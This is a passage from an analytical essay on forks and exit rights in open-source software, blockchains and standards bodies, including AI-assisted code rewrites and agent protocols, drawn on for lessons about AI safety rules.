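AI coding tools have made it much cheaper to build a working alternative to existing software without copying its code. In February 2026 an engineer at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, used an AI model to rebuild Next.js, a popular tool for making websites. The new program, vinext, is a reimplementation, meaning it does the same job with newly written code. Faulkner's *How we rebuilt Next.js with AI in one week* puts the cost of the AI at about $1,100 and reports that some customers already used the program in live products. According to InfoQ's *Cloudflare Releases Experimental Next.js Alternative Built with AI Assistance* (2026), Cloudflare labelled vinext experimental and untested at scale.

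In March 2026 a dispute began over a smaller project, chardet, and what such rewrites do to licences. Chardet is a Python library that detects the character encoding of text. Mark Pilgrim wrote and released it under the LGPL in 2006, and Dan Blanchard has maintained it since 2012. Blanchard had long wanted a permissive licence, partly because the LGPL kept chardet out of Python's standard library. He had Anthropic's Claude rewrite the whole library and released the result as version 7.0.0 under the MIT licence.

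Pilgrim objected that Blanchard had no right to do this. Programmers who want to reimplement software safely traditionally use a "clean room", in which the people writing the new code have never seen the old code. Blanchard admitted that he had worked on the old code for more than a decade but argued that only the result mattered (Willison 2026, *Can coding agents relicense open source through a "clean room" implementation*). A plagiarism detector found at most 1.29 per cent similarity between the new version and the one before it, whereas other pairs of versions often scored between 80 and 93 per cent.

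Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, doubted that low similarity settles the question. A translation of chardet into another programming language would also score low, yet most people would say it derived from the original. Claude had probably seen chardet during training, and it looked at one of the old files while it worked. But Richard Fontana, who co-wrote the LGPL's current version, said he saw no basis for concluding that the new chardet had to carry that licence. Willison leaned towards accepting the rewrite but found both sides credible.

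Blanchard replaced the code but kept the project's name, distribution channel and users, whereas people who fork a project usually take the code and leave the name behind. Corbet thought there would have been much less fuss if Blanchard had published the same program under a new name. Copyleft also restrains the people in charge of a project, because a maintainer who doesn't own all the code can't put it under other terms without the other authors' consent. If an AI rewrite is a lawful way around this, the same tools that make it easier to leave also make it easier for leaders to change the terms for those who stay.

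Asahi Linux, which adapts Linux to Apple's newer computers, had chosen the MIT licence so that other free operating systems could use its work. In November 2026 its developers announced a move to the GPL, according to Slashdot's *Asahi Linux Drops MIT and Goes Full GPL* (2026). The Russian article *Проект Asahi Linux меняет лицензию с MIT на GPL* (2026) reports that makers of commercial clones had taken unfinished code from the developers' personal copies and used AI tools to rewrite it so that the borrowing was hard to detect. The ease of copying thus led the project to tighten its terms. The GPL will help only if the law treats such rewritten code as derived from the original, a question the chardet dispute left open.

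### A stronger threat or more noise

Anyone who forks an open-source program gets the code for free, so AI that makes rewriting software cheap doesn't lower the cost of starting a fork. The main expense is maintaining the program for years. Suppose a fork needs $600,000 a year for staff, and a rival without access to the code needs the same but would once have spent another $1 million writing its own. Over five years, the rival would have spent $4 million. If AI makes the rewrite almost free, the rival still spends about $3 million.

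AI tools can also fix bugs and adapt code, so maintaining a fork may take less work. But they can make it harder to keep the fork up to date with the original. *AI slop is hard to fork*, an essay by a developer, argues that maintainers who use AI often rewrite large parts of a program at once, and everyone with a modified copy then has to resolve the conflicts. The essay offers no data, but people who maintain a fork do face the choice it describes. They can stop taking the original's improvements, spend more and more time merging them, or ask an AI to write a separate version.

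Trust is even harder to earn. A hospital or bank that depends on a program wants to know who will fix a security flaw quickly and whether they will still be there in five years. Valkey's users could get answers early because experienced contributors, several large employers and a neutral foundation backed the project. One person who generated a program in a week can't offer such guarantees, however good the code is.

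Maintainers also learn less from the announcement of a fork when forking is easier. Suppose that groups used to announce ten forks a year and five became serious rivals, because only organised people bothered. If AI tools raise the number of announcements to 100 and still only five become serious rivals, the chance that a given fork will do so falls from 50 to 5 per cent. Sensible maintainers would then ignore the announcement and look at who had joined. Something similar has happened on GitHub, where copying a project takes almost no effort and only about one copy in 3,000 became a hard fork.

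The threat of a split has become stronger where the code itself was the obstacle. HashiCorp's licence bars rivals from building competing services on newer versions of Terraform, but they could now have an AI write the same features separately, at the risk of another legal dispute. The programmer Ronacher (2026) expects such reimplementation to become much more common as code becomes easier to produce. He says he is biased, because he had long wanted the chardet library under a different licence. A vendor that relies on closed code to keep customers has more to fear than one whose customers stay for its support and reputation.

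### Who can afford to leave

The people who led the recent forks mostly had a company behind them. In 2021, Amazon Web Services announced in *Stepping up for a truly open source Elasticsearch* that it would create and maintain an open version of Elasticsearch, partly for its own services. Spacelift employed ten of OpenTofu's 31 regular contributors, and those ten made more than half of the changes by lines of code. Amazon employed 13 of Valkey's first 29 regular contributors.

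These companies were bound parties, because the new licences restricted businesses that sold competing services but not most other users. Their exit still led to better terms for ordinary users, who can now choose an open fork or, for Elastic and Redis, the original under an open licence. Cloud companies and ordinary users both wanted software that anyone could use freely. A developer that leaves a safety rule usually wants something different from the people the rule protects, so the good results of software forks don't carry over easily to AI safety rules.

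The freedom to fork may have a drawback even in software. A permissive licence lets a cloud company sell a program without paying for its development, and vendors may invest less in new software if they can't stop this. In Foster's account, large cloud providers have power over smaller vendors, a new licence shifts power to the vendor, and a fork shifts it back to the cloud providers.

Users without a wealthy ally have the same legal right to fork but are much less likely to be able to use it. In late 2024 Foster counted about 18 projects that vendors had moved to source-available licences since 2018. Only five had produced a lasting fork, and all five followed licence changes by Elastic, HashiCorp and Redis. MongoDB, whose licence change in 2018 began the trend, did not have one.

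## Blockchain hard forks: who keeps the users and the value?

People who fork a program copy its code and then have to win over users, but a blockchain fork also copies the record of who owns what, so everyone who held the old coin holds the new one too. A blockchain is a ledger that many computers, called nodes, keep in common, with transactions grouped into blocks and each block linked to the one before. On Bitcoin, the oldest blockchain, miners use computers to compete at a guessing puzzle, and the winner adds the next block and earns new coins and fees. The miners' combined computing power, or hash power, protects the ledger because anyone trying to rewrite it must outpace them.

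### How a chain splits

Each node runs software that contains the rules, such as the maximum size of a block. A hard fork begins when developers release a version with a changed rule that takes effect at a given block. When a miner produces a block under the new rule, nodes with the old software reject it and wait for one they can accept. If some miners keep making blocks under the old rules, two chains grow from the last shared block, and each side ignores the other's later blocks.

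Someone who owned 100 coins before the split now owns 100 on each chain. If the coin traded at $10 before the split, and the old chain's coin now trades at $9.20 and the new chain's at $0.50, the holder has $970 instead of $1,000 and hasn't had to choose a side. Anyone who dislikes one chain can sell its coins.

Copying the ledger removes much of the switching cost *S* in the value of leaving, *E* = *G* − *N* − *S*. The lost network benefits *N* remain, because shops, exchanges and other users may not accept the new coin. Copying only a blockchain's code does not reduce *S* in this way. *Blockchain-Oriented Software Variant Forks* (Rocha and Businge, 2022) examined 86 independent versions of blockchain software and found that developers had made 65 per cent of them to support a different blockchain.

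One danger to holders is replay. A signed payment may be valid on both chains, so a buyer who receives a coin on one can copy the payment to the other and take the matching coin there too. Developers can prevent this by changing the transaction format on one chain.

### Ethereum and the DAO theft

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a program on the Ethereum blockchain and held about $150 million in ether, Ethereum's coin. In June 2016 someone drained roughly a third of it through a flaw in the function that let dissenting investors leave with their share. The program's built-in delays kept the thief from spending the money for several weeks.

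Ethereum's leading developers proposed a hard fork that would move the ether to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. In an informal poll weighted by ether holdings, about 87 per cent of the vote was in favour, but the holders who took part had only around 5 per cent of all ether. The fork took effect on 20 July. A minority believed that nobody should alter the ledger after the fact, and kept running the old chain as Ethereum Classic. Although they had not changed the rules, they lost the Ethereum name and most of the users, who followed the developers.

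*The Blockchain Folk Theorem* (Biais, Bisière and colleagues, 2019) reports that by May 2018 Ethereum Classic had about 3.5 per cent of Ethereum's hash power, and its coin cost about 3 per cent as much as Ethereum's. In 2025 it cost less than 1 per cent as much. Having so few miners also made the chain easy to attack, and attackers rewrote thousands of its recent blocks on three occasions in August 2020.

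The split may have made Ethereum's leaders more cautious, though it didn't reverse the refund. In November 2017 a user accidentally froze more than 500,000 ether in wallets built by the company Parity. Opponents of another rule change to release the money warned that it could cause a second split. The proposal lost a poll of ether holders in April 2018, and the developers never adopted it. This evidence is only suggestive, because the Parity case had no thief to stop and the company's own code was at fault.

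### Bitcoin's block size

Bitcoin's users argued for years about how to fit in more transactions. In May 2017 many companies and most large mining pools, which combine the computing power of many miners, agreed on a compromise called SegWit2x. It combined SegWit, a change to the way blocks store signatures, with a later hard fork to double the block size. Some users also threatened to reject blocks from miners who did not support SegWit by 1 August. Miners adopted SegWit that summer, but it is hard to say whether the agreement or the threat influenced them more.

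On 1 August supporters of bigger blocks launched Bitcoin Cash, with a copy of Bitcoin's ledger and a block limit of eight megabytes instead of one. Bitcoin's main developers opposed the doubling planned under SegWit2x, and its organisers called it off in early November for lack of consensus. The companies and pools that had signed the agreement controlled most of the hash power, but they could not make users accept their coin.

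Many miners then moved to Bitcoin Cash. Biais and colleagues report that in early November Bitcoin had about 10 exahashes (10 billion billion guesses) a second and Bitcoin Cash had fewer than 2. The two were about level by 12 November, but this did not last. Bitcoin Cash cut the puzzle's difficulty when blocks came slowly, which sometimes made mining it unusually profitable. Bitcoin Cash split again in 2018, and in 2025 one of its coins cost about 0.5% as much as a bitcoin.

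Bitcoin did not adopt the larger limit, even to win these people back. Their departure may have made things easier for its developers by removing determined opponents. The split also inspired about a dozen more Bitcoin forks in December 2017, with names such as Bitcoin God and Super Bitcoin.

### Steem and Hive

Steem was a blockchain for a blogging site that paid its writers in coins. Coin holders elected 20 "witnesses", who made nearly all the blocks in place of miners, and votes were weighted by holdings. In February 2020 Justin Sun, founder of the blockchain Tron, bought Steemit, the company behind the site, along with about a fifth of all the coins. The witnesses feared that he would use his coins to take control, so they froze them. In March he removed the witnesses with the help of three exchanges, which voted with their customers' deposits.

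On 20 March the opponents launched Hive, a copy of the ledger that left out Steemit's stake and the balances of accounts that had backed Sun's witnesses. Within weeks Hive was worth more than Steem, and it still was in 2025. Most of the active community had moved, and nobody could use Steemit's coins to outvote them again.

In May 2020 Steem's new witnesses, who sided with Sun, passed a hard fork that seized coins worth about $5 million from 64 accounts, many of which belonged to Hive supporters. The users who left gained a better-run chain, but conditions on Steem became harsher. Hive's founders had also taken something from Sun by giving him no coins on the new chain, though he had paid for his Steem coins. Anyone who can copy a ledger can also edit it, so a fork can protect a community or rob a minority, depending on who makes the edit.

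### Why a copied ledger limits profits

Two economists, Abadi and Brunnermeier (2018), in *Blockchain Economics*, modelled what copying does to the people who keep a ledger. A user chooses between an established ledger A and a new one, B, and stays with A if

*s* + *κ*(2*φ* − 1) + *ζ* − *α*(*L*ᴀ − *L*ʙ) > 0.

Here *s* is the value of the records the user has on A and would lose on B, *φ* is the fraction of users on A, and *κ* is the strength of the network effect. *L*ᴀ and *L*ʙ are the fees, *α* is how much users dislike fees, and *ζ* covers other differences in quality.

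When the network effect is strong, users all end up on the same ledger. If the average user would lose records worth *S* by switching from ledger A to ledger B, everyone stays with A as long as its fee exceeds B's by less than *S*/*α*. Even if B charges nothing, A can charge almost *S*/*α* and keep everyone. If *S* is $30 and *α* is 1, that is almost $30 per user in each period. With a fork, every user has the same records on both ledgers, so they lose none by switching and A can't charge more than B for the same service.

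Abadi and Brunnermeier add that users need everyone's records to move to the new ledger, not just their own. A credit history, for example, is useless on a ledger that lenders don't use.

A fork limits profits only if new record-keepers are free to join. Suppose one incumbent record-keeper earns $10 million a year and values each year's income at 90 per cent of the previous year's, so its position is worth $100 million. A single rival can copy the ledger, but the incumbent will respond by cutting its fee to zero. The rival earns at most $10 million in its first year and nothing afterwards, so it stays out if entry costs more than $10 million. A small group of approved record-keepers can deter breakaways in the same way.

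A record-keeper with a profitable monopoly has good reason to be honest, because users who catch it cheating will leave and it will lose future profits. Once competition from forks and free entry removes those profits, something else has to keep record-keepers honest. Bitcoin does this by making blocks expensive to produce, and Abadi and Brunnermeier put its electricity use at more than Hungary's. Certifiers could have the same problem, since one that earns almost nothing has little to lose from a scandal.

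In an earlier version of the paper, Abadi and Brunnermeier warned that forks can also cause instability and leave too many ledgers, each with too few users. Their main model predicts that everyone will move to the branch with better terms, but in real splits a minority has stayed on the other branch. They account for this by letting users' preferences differ, and treat the main result as a prediction about which branch the larger group will choose.

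Users can also spread across blockchains without a fork that copies the ledger. Shin (2026), in the Bank for International Settlements paper *Tokenomics and blockchain fragmentation*, argues that secure blockchains must limit their capacity so that fees stay high enough to pay the people who maintain them. High fees drive users with small payments to chains that are cheaper because they need agreement among fewer participants. Ethereum keeps the customers who will pay most for security. By late 2025 Ethereum, Solana and Tron were each collecting fees at a rate of $500 million to $600 million a year. The result is lasting fragmentation, in which chains with lighter rules win some users without making stricter chains loosen theirs.

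### Why miners follow one another

Biais and colleagues looked at the same problem from the miners' side. In their model, a coin is worth more when more miners work on its chain, so each miner wants to be where the others are. Miners therefore stay on a chain if they expect the others to stay, and switch to a new one if they expect the others to switch, even if all of them would have preferred to stay.

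An accidental split in March 2013 shows how miners' choice of chain can depend on what they expect others to do. Miners on version 0.8 of Bitcoin's software made a block that version 0.7 rejected, and two chains formed. The 0.8 chain had most of the hash power, but keeping it would have forced everyone else to upgrade. After some discussion, the large pool BTC Guild went back to 0.7 and gave up the rewards it had earned on the 0.8 chain. Other miners followed, and the split ended after about eight hours. Bitcoin's price fell from around $48 to $36 during the split.

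Some splits last because miners own coins they can't spend yet. Biais and colleagues give an example with five equal miners. A block's reward is worth 3 if four or five miners work on its chain, 1.8 if three do, 1.2 if two do and nothing if fewer do. Suppose three miners start a new chain from a few blocks back, leaving out the old chain's latest blocks. Each of the other two miners could earn more per block on the new chain. But if either left, the old chain would have only one miner, and the rewards from those latest blocks would be worthless.

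If each miner expects to solve ten more blocks before selling, the split can last when the two miners who stay have each solved more than five of the blocks in question and the three who leave have each solved fewer than ten. After the split, each group earns rewards on its own chain, which gives it more reason to stay there. A strong preference for the old rules can have the same effect, as it probably did for Ethereum Classic.

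### Bitcoin Core and Bitcoin Knots

Most Bitcoin nodes run a program called Bitcoin Core. Until October 2025, it refused by default to pass on transactions that carried more than about 80 bytes of arbitrary data in a field meant for notes. That month its developers released a version that in effect removed this limit, arguing that people were getting around it in more harmful ways. Critics said the change would fill the ledger with images and spam that every node must process. Many of them switched to Bitcoin Knots, an alternative maintained by Luke Dashjr, and that autumn Knots ran on about a fifth of publicly visible nodes. Core's developers had planned to drop the setting that lets each user restore the old limit. They kept the setting but did not make the old limit the default again.

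Some of the critics then proposed BIP-110, a temporary rule that would restrict such data in every block. Unlike a hard fork, it would tighten the rules, so old software would accept blocks made under it. It could still split the chain, because nodes that enforced it would reject the blocks of miners who ignored it. IBTimes UK's *Bitcoin's Biggest Rule Change Faces Collapse* (2026) reported in July that miners' support had dropped to zero. Michael Saylor, whose company Strategy owns more bitcoin than any other company, also opposed the proposal.

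On 8 August 2026 the enforcing nodes began to reject blocks from miners who did not signal support. According to Dashjr's *Draft BIP*, nearly all miners carried on as before, leaving his side with about 0.15 per cent of the hash power. His chain produced two blocks and then almost stopped. Bitcoin adjusts mining difficulty every 2,016 blocks, which normally takes two weeks but would have taken this chain about 25 years.

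Faridi (2026), in *Bitcoin Improvement Proposal*, reported on 20 August that the chain had no replay protection and that supporters planned to revive it. They revived it with a hard fork to a new puzzle that existing Bitcoin mining machines can't solve. The first block under the new rules had to include a newspaper headline from 30 August. By then the chain had added eight blocks since the split, while the main chain would have added about 3,000.

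Dashjr calls his chain Bitcoin and the other one "Spamcoin", so his account is partisan, but he had no reason to understate his own side's hash power. The dispute ended in a split that almost none of Bitcoin's miners joined. The number of Knots nodes had been a poor guide to how many miners would switch. Anyone can run a node on a cheap computer, and not everyone who ran Knots supported BIP-110, whereas a miner who switched would have given up income.

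### Exit rights written into the rules

Some decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs) on Ethereum let members leave with part of the common funds, so that nobody has to split the chain. Members of a DAO hold tokens and vote on proposals, and a program pays out the money. Moloch DAO, founded in 2019 to fund work on Ethereum, introduced the "rage quit", which lets members who have not voted for a proposal exchange their shares for a proportional part of the treasury before the proposal takes effect.

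Suppose the treasury holds $1 million, divided into 100 shares, and the majority approves a $100,000 grant. If everyone stays, each share's claim on the treasury falls from $10,000 to $9,000. If the owners of 40 shares leave first, they take $400,000, and the grant comes out of the other $600,000, which leaves $8,333 for each remaining share. If everyone else leaves in time, a majority that votes itself the whole treasury gets only its own money.

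Nouns DAO has a similar rule. It sells one digital picture a day, called a Noun, and puts the proceeds into a treasury that the owners control. If owners of 20 per cent of the Nouns commit to leaving, they can fork the organisation and take their share of the treasury. In September 2023 owners of more than half of the Nouns did so, taking about $27 million.

Some of the holders who joined the fork disagreed with Nouns DAO's spending, but others had bought Nouns, the DAO's tokens, because they were selling for less than their share of the treasury. Each Noun in the fork gave its holder a claim on about 35 ether, so someone who had paid 30 could make a quick profit of 5. Most of those who joined then withdrew their money instead of running the new organisation. Such an exit right rewards people for leaving whenever the tokens are cheap, even if the organisation is well run, so a wave of departures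 is not reliable evidence of bad leadership.

Lido, which stakes ether for its users to help run Ethereum, adopted a different arrangement in 2025, called dual governance. Owners of Lido's LDO token vote on its rules, but the users, who hold a separate token called stETH, bear much of the risk. Users who object to a decision can now lock up their stETH. Once they have locked 1 per cent of all stETH, the decision is delayed, and the delay grows as they lock more. At 10 per cent, decisions stop until those who want to leave have withdrawn their ether.

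Of these designs, Lido's is the closest to a safeguard for protected parties, because it gives leverage to people who depend on the rules but have no vote on them. It may also be open to abuse. In mid-2025, the 1 per cent needed to delay a decision was about 90,000 ether, worth over $200 million. A few very large holders could have locked up that much to delay a decision they disliked and got it back afterwards.

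### Who bears the harm

When a blockchain splits, most of the loss falls on its coin holders. If careless new rules let attackers rewrite the ledger, the coin loses value, and its holders can sell it or refuse to use it. When Bitcoin split in 2013, its price fell within hours, which gave miners and developers a strong reason to repair the split. By contrast, a developer that stopped following an AI safety rule and released a dangerous model could harm people who had never used it.

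The network effect also limits how much anyone gains by leaving a blockchain. Dashjr's supporters copied Bitcoin's entire record of ownership, but their coins were of little use unless other people accepted them. A copied AI model works just as well if nobody else uses it, so someone who copies one to escape a safety rule does not have to persuade anyone else to join them.

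## Split standards bodies: when do rivals reunite?

A group that leaves a standards body can write its own specification, but it needs other people to adopt it, just as the founders of a new cryptocurrency need people to accept their coin. That need sometimes brings the two sides back together, though W3C and WHATWG, the rival groups behind HTML, took 15 years to agree on a single text.

### How a standards body works

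Hundreds of standards bodies exist, and *Four Paths to Compatibility* (Farrell and Simcoe, 2011) describes how their rules differ. Some admit anyone with an interest, while others charge high fees and accept only selected companies. Standards bodies decide by consensus, which usually means a large majority. Most officially accredited bodies require a supermajority vote and a formal reply to every objection made in good faith. Because adoption is usually voluntary, a body's approval of a standard matters partly as a sign that members intend to use it.

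Members also need rules about patents, because one standard may depend on hundreds of them. The MPEG-2 video standard, for example, involves 425 patents with 28 owners (Schmalensee, *Standard-Setting, Innovation Specialists, and Competition Policy*). A patent owner could wait until manufacturers have committed to a standard and then demand a much higher fee than they expected, which economists call hold-up. Many bodies therefore make members disclose relevant patents and license them on reasonable terms, and some insist on free licences.

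Companies have several reasons to leave a large standards body. Van Wegberg (2003), in *The grand coalition versus competing coalitions*, notes that a large body has more technologies to compare and more rivals who may deliberately delay a decision. Rules that stop a few companies from dominating also give those companies a reason to go elsewhere. A small group of like-minded companies can decide faster and gives each member more influence. Some companies look for the body most likely to approve their technology.

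### Committees and markets

*Coordination through Committees and Markets* (Farrell and Saloner, 1988) compares two ways of choosing a standard when two companies want a common one but each prefers its own technology. In a committee, they negotiate before either commits, and at each meeting a company can insist on its own technology or give way. In a market, they don't negotiate. Each can launch its own technology, a step it can't undo, or wait and follow the other.

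Two companies that each insist on their own standard in a committee can meet again, but if both launch at once in a market, they are stuck with incompatible products. Committees therefore produce a common standard more often. They also take longer, because a company that insists risks only delay, while a company that waits in a market may lose to a rival that launches first.

A simple version of the game shows how large these effects can be. Suppose each company gets 6 if both use its technology, 4 if both use its rival's and 2 if each uses its own. Each round of delay reduces the value of later payoffs by a sixth. If both give way at the same meeting, they have still not chosen a technology and have to meet again.

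In equilibrium, each company chooses at random, with odds that make its rival's two options equally good. In the market, each company has a 60 per cent chance of launching in any round. Launching is then worth 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 6 = 3.6. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 = 3.6, because the company either follows its rival, worth 4, or goes to another round, worth 3 after the delay. In the committee, each company insists about 77 per cent of the time. In a mixed system, companies negotiate but may also launch without an agreement.

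| | Chance of a common standard | Average number of rounds | Average payoff to each company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market | 57% | 1.2 | 3.6 |
| Committee | 100% | 2.9 | 3.8 |
| Mixed | 68% | 1.2 | 3.9 |

The three systems rank in the same order by payoff as they did in Farrell and Saloner. The committee is slower than the market but has higher payoffs even after counting the delay, and the mixed system has the highest. In the mixed system, the chance to launch cuts arguments short, while a company that would rather not fight can still give way at a meeting. With these numbers, the added speed also leads to a split in about a third of cases. If agreement matters more relative to winning, the mixed system behaves more like a committee.

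Another way to end a deadlock is to let an outsider decide. Farrell and Simcoe (2009) found that even a neutral party who doesn't know which proposal is better can improve on both endless argument and an immediate random choice.

*Forking, Fragmentation, and Splintering* (Simcoe and Watson, 2019) describes a real case that followed the mixed pattern. In early 1997, two groups of companies launched incompatible modems for faster internet access. US Robotics sold one type, and Rockwell, Motorola and Lucent backed the other. By October just over half of internet providers had upgraded, but none of the largest had, because they did not want to choose the standard that lost.

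Slow sales put pressure on the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency where both groups were negotiating. In February 1998 it announced agreement on a standard that combined the two technologies, much sooner than the two years it had forecast. US Robotics seemed to be ahead in the market but accepted the compromise, partly because its rivals had agreed to include much of its patented technology. Its early launch had given it something to bargain with, but had also led to a year in which many customers waited.

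### The web's two rule-makers

The web split lasted much longer. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) was responsible for the specification of HTML, the language of web pages. After publishing HTML 4.01 in 1999, W3C turned to a stricter language called XHTML, hoping that one clean format would work on televisions and other devices as well as in browsers. But a single syntax error could stop an XHTML page from loading, and browser makers also had to support the many imperfect pages already on the web.

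In June 2004, the browser makers Opera and Mozilla asked a W3C workshop to support extending HTML for web applications. Participants voted 11 to 8 against the idea and 14 to 8 against a narrower version, but 19 to 0 for combining existing formats, mainly for mobile phones (W3C, 2004). About 60 people attended and the polls were not binding, but W3C decided not to put resources into the browser makers' proposal.

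Ian Hickson of Opera wrote that every browser maker present had favoured some version of it but that other members easily outnumbered them, according to W3C's *2004WebAppsWorkshop/reactions*. Years later he complained that the browser makers had begged to do the work at W3C and that W3C had said no. Dubost (2011) replied that most W3C members had said no. Both accounts can be true, since many of those members did not make browsers and had different problems to solve.

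Two days after the workshop, Hickson and colleagues from Opera and Mozilla started their own group, the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG). Mozilla's *WHATWG* also lists Apple employees among the founders. The group extended HTML in ways that worked with existing pages, and browser makers tried out new features while the specification was still changing.

In 2007 W3C resumed work on HTML and promised in the project's charter to seek convergence with WHATWG. W3C had not contacted the group while drafting the charter, according to WHATWG's *W3C restarts HTML effort*. The History of the Web's *When Standards Divide* reports that W3C started from WHATWG's text and made Hickson its editor. W3C let the XHTML group's charter expire in 2009.

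This reunion did not last, because WHATWG wanted a "living standard" that editors updated continuously, while W3C wanted finished, numbered versions. In 2012 they agreed to do both, which left two texts that could diverge. W3C approved HTML5 in October 2014, when people were already using many of its features.

Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla, which made the four main browser engines, gave WHATWG a formal structure in 2017. WHATWG's *Further working mode changes* describes a Steering Group of those four companies to settle disputes, and a policy under which contributors license relevant patents free of charge. The change removed one of W3C's main advantages, and the two bodies began exploring a partnership that December.

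In April 2018 all four browser makers opposed W3C's plan to approve its own new version of the DOM, the standard that lets programs read and change a web page. W3C's version did not go ahead, according to *Browser vendors win war with W3C over HTML and DOM standards*. W3C's hundreds of other members could approve a text, but browsers would follow it only if their makers implemented it.

W3C and WHATWG settled their split in an agreement that both approved in May 2019 (W3C, 2019). WHATWG develops HTML and the DOM, and W3C stopped publishing rival versions. W3C can raise objections, first with WHATWG's editors and Steering Group and then with its own technical advisers and director. It can also endorse dated copies of WHATWG's text or refuse to. If all negotiation fails, W3C may fork the text by publishing a different version, but WHATWG may then end the agreement. W3C later agreed to move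 six more specifications to WHATWG (W3C, 2021).

Web developers gained a single text and an HTML that kept old pages working. W3C said it made the agreement because two competing texts were generally harmful. But W3C members outside the browser industry lost much of their power over HTML. WHATWG is more open than many standards bodies in that anyone can propose changes to its standards without paying a fee. However, only companies that make a browser engine with a significant market share can join its Steering Group, so people who write websites or depend on them have no seat there.

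The browser makers were themselves bound by the standards, and their exit probably served most users well. A browser that can't display popular pages loses users, so incompatibility hurt the companies too. They have less incentive to serve a blind person who needs a page to work with a screen reader, because a browser that handles this badly still works for most people. W3C can press WHATWG on accessibility and withhold its endorsement, but it can no longer outvote the browser makers.

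### Splits that did not fully heal

Simcoe and Watson distinguish disputes in which both sides want a common standard from those in which one side benefits from incompatibility. The first kind, like the dispute over modems, tends to end once waiting becomes expensive. In the second kind, one company tries to connect to another's customers and the other keeps breaking the connection. In the late 1990s, AOL repeatedly blocked rival messaging services from reaching its users because its large network was an advantage it didn't want to share.

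In 2006, ISO approved the OpenDocument Format (ODF), the format for office documents that OpenOffice.org used. Microsoft, whose Office programs dominated the market, promoted its own format, Office Open XML (OOXML). Farrell and Simcoe report that Microsoft submitted OOXML to ISO in response to requests from the European Union. It went first through Ecma International, another standards body, and then through a fast-track procedure for approving existing standards.

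In September 2007, only 17 of the 32 national members with full participation rights voted for OOXML, short of the required two-thirds. After revisions, 24 voted for it in March 2008. Brazil, India, South Africa and Venezuela appealed without success, and ISO published it that November. Critics also objected to how some countries had decided their votes. Sweden's standards institute had annulled its own 2007 vote because one company had voted more than once, and Microsoft admitted that an employee had offered business partners incentives to support the format.

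The two formats never merged. Microsoft Office has been able to open and save ODF files since 2009, and LibreOffice can read Microsoft's format. Farrell and Simcoe note that such converters let each side keep its own system, though the conversion may be imperfect. Someone who moves a complicated document between the programs may have to repair its layout, but this problem is seldom bad enough to make either side give up its format.

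In 2003 the Chinese government backed one side of a standards split by announcing that wireless devices sold in China would have to use its own security standard, WAPI, instead of the security part of Wi-Fi. The encryption method was secret, and foreign manufacturers would have had to work with designated Chinese companies to use it. Intel said it would not comply, the US government protested, and in April 2004 China postponed the requirement indefinitely.

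In 2006 ISO's national members rejected WAPI and approved the international Wi-Fi security standard instead. China kept WAPI, and in 2009 its regulators began to approve mobile phones with Wi-Fi as long as they also supported WAPI. Apple added WAPI to the iPhone it sold there in 2010. Manufacturers paid to support an extra standard, but travellers could still connect to ordinary Wi-Fi networks. Chinese phones supported both standards because customers needed compatibility and the government controlled phone approvals.

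### Protocols for AI agents

AI agents carry out tasks by using other software, so they need standard ways to connect to it. Without a shared protocol, connecting 10 AI applications to 100 tools could take as many as 1,000 separate connectors. A shared protocol cuts this to 110 implementations, because each application and each tool needs to support it only once.

In November 2024, Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which mainly connects AI agents to tools and data. Its competitor OpenAI adopted MCP in March 2025, and Google announced support in April. Google also launched Agent2Agent (A2A), which lets agents from different companies pass tasks to one another. Because the two protocols do different jobs, they can work together.

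IBM had launched a closer rival to A2A, the Agent Communication Protocol, in March 2025. Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation that June, and IBM's team joined A2A in August and wound down its own protocol. In December Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, which Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block had set up within the Linux Foundation. A neutral owner reduces the risk of sudden changes of terms like those at Redis and Terraform.

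IBM and Google agreed on a single agent protocol within months, while the web's standards bodies took 15 years to reunite. Neither agent protocol had many users yet, so the side that gave way had little to abandon. Farrell and Simcoe list early standardisation, before companies commit to different designs, as one way to avoid deadlock.

Standards for shopping proved more contentious. In September 2025 OpenAI and the payments company Stripe released the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which lets people buy goods through a chatbot. Google released a protocol for payments by AI agents the same month, and in January 2026 it added the Universal Commerce Protocol, developed with Shopify and several large retailers. Whoever shapes these rules may influence which company's assistant handles sales between shops and their customers, so each sponsor has more to gain from winning. Shops can also support more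 than one protocol, much as they accept several payment cards, so there is less pressure to merge.

### Why safety standards lack the same pull

In Simcoe and Watson's model, a company gains *b* from using the technology it prefers and *c* from using the same one as its rival. If *c* is larger than *b*, it would rather give up its preference than remain incompatible. For an AI safety rule, as for a boiler standard, *c* may be close to zero, in which case each developer does best to follow the rule it prefers. If they all prefer the cheapest rule, they will agree on it without negotiating, but their agreement won't be evidence that the rule is safe.

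A common safety standard would save developers from paying twice for the same work. Suppose one country requires an audit that costs a developer $5 million and another requires a laxer one that costs $2 million. The developer pays $7 million to sell in both. It would save $2 million if both countries accepted the strict audit and $5 million if both accepted the lax one, so it has reason to support a single standard, preferably the lax one. The outcome depends on whether the stricter country refuses to accept the lax audit.

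An industry group, like a government, can give a safety rule a network effect. Since 2006, the Wi-Fi Alliance, which owns the Wi-Fi trademark, has required strong encryption in the devices it certifies. A manufacturer that left it out would lose the right to use the logo, and its devices couldn't join networks that relied on that encryption. Agent protocols could similarly block connections from agents that can't prove who authorised them.

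The first version of MCP had no standard way to check authorisation. Its developers added one in March 2025 but left it optional, so the protocol's success gave companies a strong reason to support MCP and a much weaker one to support the check. Even a compulsory check would apply only when an agent connects to other software, and someone who asks a model for help making a biological weapon may not need such a connection.

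## Companies that choose their own auditors, raters and supervisors

A safety standard protects people only if somebody checks that companies follow it, and companies often choose and pay the checker themselves. Factories hire their own environmental auditors, and companies that sell bonds pay agencies to rate those bonds. A certifier that fails a client may lose that client to a more lenient rival, though people may stop trusting its approval if it passes everyone.

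### Why a strong product can use a friendly certifier

*A Model of Forum Shopping, with Special Reference to Standard Setting Organizations* (Lerner and Tirole, 2006) describes this choice in three stages. First, a sponsor, meaning whoever promotes a product or standard, picks a certifier. Certifiers differ in how much weight, *α*, they give to the sponsor's profit compared with the benefit to users. Next, the certifier studies the product, learns its hidden quality and decides whether to endorse it. Finally, users decide whether to adopt the product, knowing how friendly the certifier is to sponsors.

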